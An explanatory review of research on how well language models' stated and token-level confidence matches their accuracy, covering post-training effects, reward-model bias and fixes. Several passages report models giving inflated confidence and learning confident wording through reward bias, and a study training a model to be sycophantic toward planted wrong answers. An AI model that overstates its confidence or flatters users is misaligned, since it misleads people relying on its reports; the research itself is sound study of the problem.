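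Claude's confidence scores vary widely partly because of the choice of questions. A model should give 25 to a question it recognises as unknowable, so a good model will give many low scores on this test. Users ask fewer such questions, and they rarely explain what 25 and 50 should mean.

Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested flagship models from six companies on something closer to office work. Each model had to answer 41 questions from a collection of invented financial documents, three times each, and give a confidence from 0 to 100. In one condition the collection held only the documents that mattered, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave every answer a score of 90 or more. They were right on 83% and 85% of them. In the other condition the models had to find the evidence among irrelevant documents:

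| Model | Share of scores at 90–100 | Mean confidence in that band | Accuracy in that band |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96% | 98.4% | 81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90% | 99.0% | 80% |
| Muse-Spark 1.2 | 82% | 97.4% | 78% |
| GLM-5.3 | 70% | 93.1% | 92% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69% | 93.5% | 89% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 62% | 94.0% | 93% |

At the top of the confidence scale, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Muse-Spark were overconfident by 17 to 19 points. GLM, Claude and Qwen stated confidence within 5 points of their accuracy there, and they gave lower confidence scores more often.

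Most models have too few answers below 90 for a curve of their own. Pooling all six models in the harder condition gives a rough one:

| Confidence | Answers | Mean confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 60 | 25 | 36% | 4% |
| 60–79 | 39 | 71% | 41% |
| 80–89 | 95 | 85% | 64% |
| 90–100 | 564 | 96% | 85% |

Accuracy rises with stated confidence but falls short of it in every band, and the gap is widest in the lower bands. Claude Fable 5's confidence scores are also less reliable in the 80s than in the 90s. Of its 26 answers scored in the 80s, 17 (65%) were right. A user who had found its scores in the 90s reliable would trust its scores in the 80s far too much.

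The 723 answers in the pooled table come from only 41 questions, two of which were defective. Sánchez, the sole author, works for a company, Toryx, and is developing the audit method further. The automatic grader also marked some correct answers wrong because of their wording, such as "$8.4M" when the expected answer was "$8.4 million". Accepting such variants changed 46 verdicts from wrong to right, about 3% of the total over both conditions. Under a provisional regrading, the share of wrong answers with a confidence of 80 or more fell from 72% to about 50%. The models were therefore probably less overconfident than the tables suggest.

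Smaller commercial models do worse on mathematics. *When Words Fall Short* (2026) reports that GPT-5 mini had an ECE of 18 points and an AUROC of 0.64, while Claude Haiku 4.5 had an ECE of 30 points and an AUROC of 0.58.

Stated confidence can cluster much lower on unusual tasks. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) describes a test in which models guessed a writer's age. GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was 62, compared with about 98 in the document audit, and Claude Fable 5's was 68. The scores were still of little use for judging whether a single answer was right. Their correlation with correctness was 0.12 for Claude Fable 5, about zero for GPT-5.6 Sol and −0.14 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was slightly more confident when it was wrong.

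Models can also be badly overconfident when they state lower confidence. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open geometry conjectures for which it estimated at least a 50% chance of success. Its average estimate was 61.7%, and it settled 10.3%. The model made these estimates before attempting the problems, whereas the other scores in this section rate finished answers. Selecting problems with high estimates also widens the gap, because it favours problems whose estimates are too high.

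The available figure suggests that Claude Fable 5.2, one of the newest models, is underconfident. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked it to identify who wrote anonymous texts. When it gave a confidence of 25% or more, it named the right person 87% of the time. Unless most of those scores were in the high 80s or above, they were too low. The task has a huge number of possible answers, so the result may not carry over to ordinary questions.

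### Why the scores cluster

Part of the clustering is justified. A model that gets most questions right should give most of its answers a high score, and Claude Fable 5 was right on 95% of its answers in the top band when it had only the relevant documents. But high accuracy doesn't explain why the numbers are so often round, or why they are high even when the answers are wrong.

Xiong and colleagues suggest that models imitate the way people express confidence. People usually state their confidence in round numbers, and an earlier analysis had found similar patterns in the text that such models learn from. The idea is plausible, but the evidence for it is only that the models' scores resemble people's. They didn't test whether changing the training text would change the scores.

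Dai and Wang attribute the round numbers to how often each number occurs in the training text. When they tested GPT-5.2 on an unusual scale, from 0 to 73, it chose a multiple of five 77% of the time, although only 15 of the 74 possible scores are multiples of five. On a scale from 3 to 38, it chose one 58% of the time, and 9% of its replies fell clearly outside the permitted range. With the sampling temperature at 1, which lets less likely tokens through more often, 88% of its scores on the ordinary scale were still multiples of five.

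These tests are good evidence that models prefer round numbers, but they don't establish why. Dai and Wang found that when Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B chose a score, multiples of five received more than 92% of the probability among the leading candidates. They take this as evidence that training text plays a role, but a model that usually writes round numbers must give them high probabilities, whatever the reason. Counting the numbers in the training data would be a more direct test. Even that might not separate the two explanations, since the data contains many round numbers because people write them.

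Neither explanation fully accounts for why the scores are so high, since 30 is as round a number as 90. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for a cause inside two models with about 3 billion parameters each, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Each model answered a question and then rated the answer from 0 to 99. Just before the model wrote its rating, the researchers compared the raw values its output layer gave to six high numbers, such as 85 and 90, with those it gave to six low ones, such as 10 and 20. The difference measures how strongly the model leans toward a high rating.

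Zhao and colleagues then replaced the models' wrong answers in the prompts with the right ones. In some cases this sharply reduced the leaning toward a high rating, so the model had been more confident in its own error than in the right answer. They used these cases to trace which parts of the network pushed the rating up. A small group of components in the middle and later layers produced most of the effect, and these were largely the same for different sets of questions. Removing the 3,000 most important connections, out of more than 500,000, eliminated 74–79% of the leaning.

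Weakening the push also lowered the stated confidence. On questions about little-known facts, shifting the activity of ten components reduced Qwen's expected calibration error (ECE) from 49 to 11 points and Llama's from 57 to 2. ECE fell less on multiple-choice questions about general knowledge, by at most 33% for Qwen and 57% for Llama.

ECE can fall without the confidence scores becoming more informative. Llama's ECE was lowest, at 1.8 points, when the researchers replaced the components' activity with a fixed average, which gave a Brier score of 0.161. A moderate shift gave a higher ECE, 6.3 points, but a better Brier score, 0.146. The fixed average had therefore brought confidence close to overall accuracy but removed some of the difference in confidence between right and wrong answers.

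This explanation has the strongest causal evidence of the three, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and the scores changed too. But they worked with small models and checked the result on only one larger model, with 7 billion parameters. Outsiders can't repeat the analysis on GPT, Claude or Gemini because those models' weights aren't public. It is also unclear whether post-training creates the upward push or strengthens an existing one.

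A model with this kind of bias can still assess its answer. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* found a representation of confidence in Gemma 3 27B at the token right after the answer, before the model reaches the request for a score. When the researchers copied the activity at that position from a low-confidence reply into a high-confidence one, the stated confidence fell, even though the question and answer stayed the same. Gemma's scores therefore drew on an assessment of the particular answer and were not just a fixed habit of writing "95".

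### Where models spread their scores more widely

How much a model's stated confidence clusters depends partly on the prompt. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports on GPT, Claude and Gemini models that judged whether a text was faithful to its source. Revised prompts widened the spread of scores and lowered the calibration error for every model. Models from before 2025 became less accurate judges under these prompts, while newer flagship models mostly did not. Dai and Wang's results with the 0–20 scale also suggest that the prompt affects clustering, as far as their figures can be trusted.

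Models also differ when the prompt is the same. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?*, tested models on questions about images and videos. On a set of visual mathematics problems, GPT-4.1 had an accuracy of 43% and an ECE of 53.5 points. If it was overconfident at every confidence level, its mean confidence was about 96%. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had an accuracy of 56% and an ECE of 11.1 points. Mean confidence can't differ from accuracy by more than the ECE, so o3's was at most about 67%. On that assumption about GPT-4.1, o3's mean confidence was at least 29 points lower, though its accuracy was only 13 points higher. The two models differ in their post-training, among other things.

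## How does post-training change a language model's calibration?

Post-training usually makes a language model's token probabilities more extreme. More answers get a confidence near 100%, and those answers are correct less often than their confidence implies. Stated confidence often rises too, but a before-and-after comparison is harder to interpret because pretrained models haven't been trained to state their confidence when asked. The clearest evidence comes from tests of the same model before and after post-training.

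### Why pretrained models tend to be calibrated

In pretraining, a language model predicts the next token of a text and trains on the log loss, as the image classifiers did. Suppose that in a large set of contexts that the model can't tell apart, the next token is B 70% of the time and C 30% of the time. If the model gives B a probability of q and C the rest, its average loss is

−0.7 log(q) − 0.3 log(1 − q)

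The loss is lowest, at 0.61, when q is 70%, the true frequency. At 95% the loss is 0.93. Unlike the overconfident image classifiers, a language model usually trains on most of its data only once or a few times, so it has less chance to memorise the data.

Post-training often replaces the log loss with a reward. If the reward is 1 for the right token and 0 for the wrong one, the average reward in the same contexts is

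0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q

The average reward keeps rising with q, the probability the model gives B. It is 0.58 when q is 70% and 0.70 when the model always answers B. The model with the highest average reward therefore gives a token probability of 100% to an answer that is right 70% of the time. Developers often add a penalty for moving far from the original model, which limits this effect.

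*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares three versions of Mistral 7B: the pretrained model, one with supervised fine-tuning, and one with both supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization (DPO). Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example replies and keeps the log loss used in pretraining. DPO uses pairs of replies and raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. DPO also had the worst calibration in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025). Changing the training objective thus seems to affect calibration more than further training alone.

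### The evidence from 2022 and 2023

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested pretrained Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions, measuring confidence by the token probabilities of the option letters. The largest models' calibration curves ran close to the diagonal on a wide range of questions, including some about popular misconceptions. Calibration was better in larger models and when the prompt contained a few solved examples.

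Calibration also got much worse when Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", because even the largest model gave that option too little probability.

They also ran a quick test on models that had been through RLHF, and these looked badly miscalibrated. A temperature of 2.5 largely corrected the curves on three sets of questions. On a question with two options, it lowers a token probability of 99% to 86% and 95% to 76%. Since one temperature worked for all three sets, RLHF had mostly made the models' probabilities too extreme and left much of the underlying information intact.

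Kadavath and colleagues warned that heavier reinforcement learning might cause distortions that adjusting the temperature can't correct. The shift after RLHF varies in size, so *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that predicts a separate temperature for each token. The method improved calibration by 10–50% over earlier corrections on three benchmarks.

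In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI published calibration curves for a much more capable model's token probabilities before and after post-training. Calibration was clearly worse afterwards. Developers have since stopped publishing such comparisons. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, checked the reports on nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any. Newer before-and-after evidence therefore comes from models with public weights, which are mostly much smaller.

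By 2023 it was also clear that stated confidence could be better calibrated than token probabilities after RLHF. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, compared the two in five chat models on trivia, science questions and popular misconceptions. Most of the models didn't reveal their token probabilities, so the researchers sampled ten answers to each question and used the share that agreed on the most common answer as an estimate. These are average ECEs over the three sets of questions, in percentage points:

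| Model | Estimated answer probability | Stated confidence, one guess | Stated confidence, four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 28.2 | 23.0 | 10.7 |
| GPT-4 | 24.7 | 19.2 | 9.8 |
| Claude 1 | 24.1 | 25.1 | 19.9 |
| Claude 2 | 22.6 | 20.7 | 13.1 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 27.4 | 21.8 | 13.5 |

When models gave a single guess, stated confidence was only moderately better, and for Claude 1 it was slightly worse. Most of the improvement came from a prompt that asked for four guesses and a probability for each. Tian and colleagues chose this prompt because people become less overconfident when they consider alternatives. The study tested only finished chat models, so it doesn't establish whether RLHF made stated confidence better or worse.

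### How the curve changes shape

As a simple illustration of the temperature of 2.5, suppose a pretrained model is perfectly calibrated on two-option questions and post-training multiplies its log-odds by 2.5. Answers with a token probability of 75% move to 94%, and those at 95% move to 99.9%. With 100 answers of each kind, the top bin held 100 answers before post-training, and 95% of them were right. Afterward it holds all 200, with a mean confidence of 97% and an accuracy of 85%. The answers are the same, but the top bin's point has fallen from the diagonal to 12 percentage points below it.

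In *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) found this kind of crowding when they tested Qwen2.5-14B on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. The pretrained model's token probabilities covered a wide range, but after post-training nearly all of them were close to 100%.

They also read off a provisional answer at each layer of Llama 3.1 8B, before and after post-training. When the two versions chose the same final answer, their provisional answers differed little at each layer, but the post-trained version was more confident at the end. When they chose different final answers, their provisional answers diverged sharply at one of the middle layers. Post-training had therefore made the model more confident in the answers it kept, and had also led it to new answers through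 different intermediate predictions.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, measured the change in six models on MMLU. They ran each post-trained model with the pretrained model's plain prompt and again in the chat format, which marks who wrote each message. The table gives the ECE of token probabilities, in percentage points:

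| Model | Pretrained | Post-trained, plain prompt | Post-trained, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.6 | 11.8 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.7 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 4.3 | 24.0 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 4.0 | 11.3 | 13.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.2 | 38.4 | 42.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.3 | 22.3 | 24.5 |

On average, post-training added 13 points to the ECE and the chat format added another 3. Accuracy rose in all six models, by 5 points on average, so worse answers can't explain the higher ECE. For Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy rose from 63% to 69% while the ECE more than doubled.

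The paper describes these ECEs as covering all four options of each question, but the numbers fit the chosen answers better. Gemma 3 4B was right on 58% of the questions in the chat format. If it put all its probability on one option every time, its ECE would be 42 points for the chosen answers but only 21 for all four options. The table lists 42.1. If the ECEs cover only the chosen answers, Gemma's confidence must have been close to 100% on nearly every question, and Llama 3.1 8B's mean confidence was about 86%, assuming it was overconfident in every bin.

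Stated confidence also became less well calibrated after post-training. The average ECE of stated percentages was 39 points for the pretrained models and 61 for the post-trained ones in the chat format. These figures aren't comparable with those in the table, because Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues had each model rate all four options in turn, so three-quarters of the rated answers were wrong. A model that rated every option at 90% would get an ECE of 65 points.

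*Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) found that post-trained Qwen3 models had a lower ECE and a higher AUROC than their pretrained versions, for every size and all three confidence measures in the study. By contrast, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found a much higher ECE after post-training in both Qwen3 models they tested. The effect of post-training on the same model family probably depends on the questions and on how researchers obtain the confidence score.

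Where post-training has mainly stretched a model's confidence scale, the pretrained model can help correct it. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) takes questions on which the two versions agree and, without using the correct answers, fits a temperature that brings the post-trained model's confidence close to the pretrained model's. For a version of Llama 3.1 8B with supervised fine-tuning and DPO, this reduced the ECE on medical questions from 25.2 to 5.4 points. The pretrained model can also be a smaller one from another company. Using Gemma 3 12B reduced GPT-4o's ECE from 21.2 to 7.0 points.

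### Reward models that favour confident replies

RLHF starts with pairs of replies that people have compared. A reward model learns to give the preferred reply a higher score R than the rejected one, by minimising

loss = −log σ(R(preferred) − R(rejected))

where σ turns the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write replies with high scores. If confident wording raises the score whether or not the answer is right, the language model learns to use confident wording.

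In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested reward models for a bias toward high stated confidence. They made two copies of each reply, adding a confidence of 7 to 10 to one and 0 to 3 to the other. The reward models consistently scored the high-confidence copy higher, even when people had rejected the reply. The usual training pairs contain few numerical confidence ratings, so reward models have little data from which to learn when high confidence is justified.

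Hedged wording also lowers the score. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that a reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source project, gave plain statements an average score of 4.0, emphatic ones 0.8 and hedged ones −1.9. People relied on plain statements 86% of the time, emphatic ones 89% and hedged ones 10%.

Leng and colleagues also compared stated confidence before and after RLHF. On common-sense questions, Llama 3 8B and another model gave a wider spread of scores before RLHF and mostly high scores afterwards. They conclude that RLHF made calibration worse, but their results are mixed. For Llama 3 8B, ECE was lower after RLHF in 9 of 12 comparisons.

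The results on school mathematics show how both findings can be true. When the model reasoned before answering, RLHF raised its accuracy from 55% to 74%, and its ECE fell from 44 to 26 points. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, its mean stated confidence rose only from 98.5% to 99.6%. Confidence had almost no room to rise, so the gain in accuracy narrowed the gap between the two.

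One of the corrections that Leng and colleagues tried changes the reward during training. It adds this bonus to the reply's score:

bonus = 2 × (r − average r) × (s − 0.5)

Here r is the score of the reply without its stated confidence, and s is that confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. High confidence raises the reward for a better-than-average reply and lowers it for a worse-than-average one. On common-sense questions, Llama's ECE was 4.6 points with this bonus and 17.3 after ordinary RLHF. AUROC was 0.58 in both cases, so discrimination did not improve.

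A bias towards pleasing users could also affect token probabilities. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) rewarded Qwen3-8B for agreeing with wrong answers planted in the prompt and for using confident words. The model's ECE on 1,000 MMLU questions was 9.7 points before this training and 10.3 after. This difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.38), so the paper doesn't establish the collapse named in its title. The training may have been too weak. Qwen3-8B had corrected the planted answer in two of three sample prompts before the training, and Sahoo suggests that its earlier instruction training made it resistant.

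### Greater confidence in the model's own answers

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that the chat format raised ECE in all six models they studied, and they suspected that models rate an answer more highly when it appears as their own. To test this, they showed each post-trained model a question with a proposed answer, placed in either the assistant's earlier message or the user's message, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The researchers supplied the answers in both conditions, so the model had not worked out the ones that appeared as its own.

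All six models were more confident in the assistant's answers. Average confidence was 18 points higher when models stated percentages and 27 points higher when they used phrases from "very low" to "very high". When the prompt asked whether the answer was true, the token probability of "true" was 16 points higher. The effect on stated percentages ranged from 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 35 points for Qwen3 30B.

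Developers could use this finding without retraining a model. To get a confidence score, they can present the model's answer as if the user had suggested it. This reduced the average ECE by 18 points for stated percentages and by 10 for the token probability of "true". The benefit may be smaller in ordinary use, because three-quarters of the answers in the experiment were wrong, so almost any drop in stated confidence brought it closer to the accuracy. Users mostly see the answer a model considers best, which is right much more often.

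### Rewards for correctness alone

RLVR replaces the reward model with a checker that gives 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. This removes the reward model's bias toward confident wording, but the reward still doesn't depend on how confident the language model is. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) proves that a model earns the highest reward by putting all its probability on a single right response, unless training includes a term that keeps responses varied. On a new question, the model can then be almost certain of a wrong response.

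Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with a common form of RLVR, which samples several responses to each question and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. On problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, the model's mean confidence rose from 88% to above 98% during training. A version of ECE that counts only overconfident bins also rose, from 31.2 to 36.2 points, even though the model became more accurate.

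This confidence appears to be calculated from token probabilities. Ma and colleagues define it as the product of the probabilities of all tokens in the response. But for a solution of 1,000 tokens with a probability of 99% each, that product is only 0.004%, so a mean of 88% must come from some adjustment for length. The measure reflects how predictable the solution's wording is to the model, which need not match the probability that the final answer is right. The rise during training is therefore better evidence than the size of the gap.

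Reinforcement learning on reasoning doesn't always inflate stated confidence, as o3's results on visual mathematics suggest.

### Rewards for calibrated confidence

Developers can also include stated confidence in the reward. The bonus that Leng and colleagues used changes in a straight line with confidence, so a model always earns most by stating either 0 or 10 on their scale. A proper scoring rule avoids this problem, because its average is best when the stated confidence equals the true chance of being right. The log loss is one example. Another is the squared error used in a method known as RLCR, which Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, write as

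reward = z − (c − z)²

Here z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. For answers that are right 70% of the time, the averages are:

| Stated confidence | Average penalty | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| 95% | 0.27 | 0.43 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.40 |

With a reward for correctness alone, the average reward would be 0.70 in every row. The combined reward also favors answers that are more likely to be right, because a model that states its true chance p of being right gets an average reward of p², which rises with p.

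In tests by Ma and colleagues, RLCR and a related method greatly reduced the ECE of Qwen3-8B compared with ordinary RLVR, but the model solved fewer problems. They attribute this to a conflict between accuracy and calibration in an overconfident model. If correct responses tend to have higher confidence, a training step that makes them more likely also raises average confidence, which is already too high, and a step that lowers confidence makes correct responses less likely.

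They therefore gave the reasoning and the stated confidence separate rewards, each of which affected only its own tokens. They scored the stated confidence against the correctness of that response (1 or 0) and against the share of correct answers among all responses to the same question, which is a steadier target. On five mathematics benchmarks, the trained model's average ECE was 12.8 points, compared with 43.5 for the original Qwen3-8B. Its accuracy was 12 points higher than the original's, about the same as with ordinary RLVR.

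But rewards of this kind may leave the clustering in place. Wang and colleagues found that before such training, Qwen3-8B and two other small models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses. When they trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, ECE fell but AUROC didn't rise. The model still used only a few values and mainly changed how often it stated each one.

The clustering persists because reinforcement learning learns only from responses the model produces. Wang and colleagues show that the push towards a confidence value is proportional to how often the model already states it. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being right, and it states 95% in 98 of 100 responses and 30% in the other two. Stating 30% earns a much higher reward, but the push towards it is about 13 times weaker than if the model stated the two values equally often.

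The trained model therefore lowered its confidence too little on hard questions. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on one set of mathematics problems than on an easier set, but its mean stated confidence was only 9.7% lower. A user would see nearly the same confidence scores on both sets.

Wang and colleagues propose a round of supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning, to teach the model to use the whole confidence scale. They sample 50 responses to each question and set each response's target confidence halfway between its own score (1 if correct, 0 if wrong) and the share of the 50 that are correct. If the model gets a question right 30% of the time, correct responses get a target of 65% and wrong ones 15%. Across the 50 responses, the targets average 30%, which matches the difficulty of the question, and they still separate correct responses from wrong ones.

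The training data contains equal numbers of responses for each target confidence score, because otherwise 61% of the targets would be exactly 0 or 1. The model learns confidence scores from all responses but learns reasoning only from the correct ones. After this initial training, five methods that reward calibrated confidence produced lower calibration errors and better discrimination on 16 benchmarks, while accuracy stayed similar.

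## Does the same confidence score mean the same thing on every task?

Answers with the same confidence score can be much more accurate on one task than on another. On logic puzzles from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, the stated confidence of OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 86%, but only 36% of its answers were right. On reading questions from the SAT, a college admission test, its confidence averaged 79% and 93% of its answers were right, so a user comparing the two averages would have put more trust in the less accurate set of answers.

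These figures come from Michael and colleagues, whose 11 models date from 2024 and 2025. The overall gap between confidence (88%) and accuracy (79%) combines errors in both directions, as the averages for five of the six question sets show:

| Question set | Task | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT-EN | Reading comprehension | 82% | 94% | −12 points |
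| SciQ | Science trivia | 91% | 96% | −5 points |
| BoolQ | True-or-false trivia | 92% | 82% | +10 points |
| HaluEval | Rating supplied answers, about half of them false | 69% | 52% | +17 points |
| LSAT-AR | Logic puzzles | 84% | 59% | +25 points |

The models were underconfident on the two easiest sets and overconfident on the rest. Mean confidence was slightly higher on the logic puzzles than on the reading questions, though accuracy was 35 points lower.

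The averages for all six sets, weighted by the number of questions, are 81% and 72%, not 88% and 79%. The higher figures probably come from counting 10% confidence in a supplied answer as 90% confidence that it is false, which would raise both averages.

The question format may explain some of the underconfidence. On the reading, science and logic questions, the models had to divide 100% among the options, which left less for their top choice. But the models were most overconfident on the logic questions, which used this same format, so it can't explain why the question sets differ so much.

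Difficulty also depends on the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 were both right on 97% of the logic puzzles that GPT-4o mostly failed. Gemini's average stated confidence was 98%, while o3's was only 82%.

### Changing only the difficulty

The five sets differ in subject and format as well as difficulty. Michael and colleagues built a sixth set, LifeEval, to vary difficulty alone. Each question gives a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model predicts the age at death and gives the probability that its prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the actual age.

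US life tables supply the true probability. For a guess g and a margin r, it is a sum over every age i from g − r to g + r:

P = Σ S_i × q_i

Here S_i is the chance that the person lives to age i, and q_i is the chance that a person who reaches that age dies at it. Each stated confidence can therefore be compared with a known probability, not just with a single right or wrong outcome.

With a margin of 1 year, the models stated an average confidence of 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, they stated 80.5%, and the true probability was 92.0%.

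Five of the models were reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering. The other six were chat models:

| | Reasoning models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| True probability that the guess is within the margin | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Mean stated confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| ECE | 3.7 points | 15.0 points |
| Correlation between confidence and true probability | 0.94 | 0.48 |
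| Share of scores that are multiples of five | 61% | 91% |

The best possible guesses would have had a true probability of 56.8%, so both groups guessed ages almost as well as anyone could. They differed in how well they judged their guesses.

Michael and colleagues also measured how fast overconfidence grows with difficulty. A slope of 0 means confidence falls as much as accuracy does on harder questions, and a slope of 1 means confidence doesn't fall at all. The slope was 0.05 for DeepSeek-R1 and 1.00 for Claude Haiku 3, whose confidence averaged 80%.

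Some reasoning models may have remembered the life tables from training. About 71% of the responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro showed strong signs of recall. Only 0.1% of the responses from Claude Sonnet 3.7 showed such signs, yet that model had an ECE of 4.0 points and a slope of 0.18. So recall can't explain the whole advantage of the reasoning models.

### The hard-easy effect

Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people, too, are overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. They call this the hard-easy effect. Michael and colleagues consider regression to the mean the simplest explanation. Confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, so when difficulty changes, confidence moves less than accuracy does. In its simplest form:

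confidence = m + k × (accuracy − m)

The number k lies between 0 and 1, and m is the accuracy at which confidence is correct. Subtracting accuracy from both sides gives

confidence − accuracy = (1 − k) × (m − accuracy)

Stated confidence is higher than accuracy on tasks with accuracy below m and lower than accuracy on tasks above it. A line through the hardest and easiest LifeEval questions has a slope of k = 0.56 and m = 66%. The line predicts a stated confidence of about 51% on questions with a true probability of 40%.

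This explanation doesn't depend on a motive, such as the wish to appear competent that some psychologists have proposed for people. But regression alone would leave average confidence about right, and on LifeEval it was 61% when it should have been 53%. Michael and colleagues suggest that models' confidence, like people's, also fails to account for relevant knowledge they lack.

The hard-easy effect can also be an artefact of how researchers sort questions. If they label questions as hard because the models got them wrong, they include some that the models missed by bad luck, and confidence on those will look too high. LifeEval avoids this problem because the life tables determine the difficulty before any model answers.

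### When two rising curves combine into a falling one

Mixing tasks can produce a calibration curve that is true of none of them. Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers on a hard task and 100 on an easy one, and marks every answer either 95 or 85:

| | Right answers among those marked 95 | Right answers among those marked 85 |
|---|---|---|
| Hard task | 56 of 80 (70%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Easy task | 19 of 20 (95%) | 72 of 80 (90%) |
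| Both together | 75 of 100 (75%) | 84 of 100 (84%) |

On each task, answers marked 95 are right more often than answers marked 85. In the combined data, the 85s are right more often, because most of them come from the easy task and most of the 95s come from the hard one. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. The AUROC is 0.54 on the hard task and 0.55 on the easy one, but 0.43 on the combined data, which is worse than chance.

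The reversal happens only if the assistant gives high scores more often on the harder task. GPT-4o was more confident on average on logic puzzles than on reading questions, which suggests that this can happen. A user who practised on such a mixture without separating the tasks would learn to trust an 85 more than a 95, which is wrong for both tasks.

Mixing different kinds of input can also hide calibration errors. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2026) simulated three kinds of input. The true log-odds were 1 lower than the reported confidence implied on the first kind, 1 higher on the second, and the same on the third. A score of 80% then corresponds to true rates of about 60%, 92% and 80%, respectively. If the three kinds are equally common at that score, the combined rate is 77%, close enough to 80% that the miscalibration looks minor.

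They also developed a method for finding such groups when they aren't known in advance. It learns to place inputs with similar calibration errors near each other, then averages the errors in each neighbourhood. Hidden groups were common across 12 language models and four benchmarks, though some models had much the same bias throughout a benchmark.

A low overall calibration error can hide much larger errors on some kinds of request. In their December audit, *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Brom and Weigang (2026) tested models that receive a text, a question and a list of options and return a probability for each option. One of them, the multilingual version of Laya, sorted short Portuguese requests by what the user wanted. After temperature scaling, its ECE was 4.5 points overall but 31.2 points on requests about dates and times. The median across the kinds of request was 14.2 points.

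Brom and Weigang acknowledge that part of this difference is noise. They included groups with as few as 30 requests, and a group that small could easily show an ECE above 10 points by chance. Another audit, *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026), found a similar pattern in forecasts of whether AI agents would complete their tasks. The overall gaps were 1.7 points for forecasts of success and 4.2 for forecasts of failure, but three subgroups had gaps of 10.5 to 14.2 points.

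### Language and subject

*Beyond the Final Layer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared token probabilities on multiple-choice exam questions in English and 14 other languages. It tested eight model families, with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Llama 3 had an ECE of 4.6 points in English and an average of 23.1 in the other languages, where it was mostly underconfident. Aya, a model built for many languages, was overconfident in all of them. Qwen3, whose training data covers 119 languages, had a much smaller gap, with an ECE of 12.1 points in English and 13.7 in the other languages.

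Llama's underconfidence may partly reflect how the researchers measured confidence. In Arabic, its accuracy was 38% and its ECE was 33 points. If it was underconfident in every bin, its mean confidence was about 5%, which is possible only if most of the probability went to tokens other than the four option letters. But Zhou and colleagues also found a gap between English and other languages when they scored the options in different ways.

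Models also get fewer questions right in most other languages, so part of the language effect could be the hard-easy effect. Grimbly (2026) examined this in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* by giving seven models the same questions in English and 16 African languages. In the African languages, the models' accuracy was half as high as in English, their ECE was 19 points higher, and their AUROC was 0.60 instead of 0.82.

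Grimbly then kept only the hardest English questions, so that English accuracy fell to match accuracy in the African languages. The difference in AUROC almost disappeared, and the models' calibration became 9 points worse in English than in the African languages. However, a comparison at equal English difficulty left 54% to 91% of the AUROC gap, and the models still usually got fewer of the African-language questions right. The study therefore can't separate weaker confidence scores from questions that are harder for the models in those languages.

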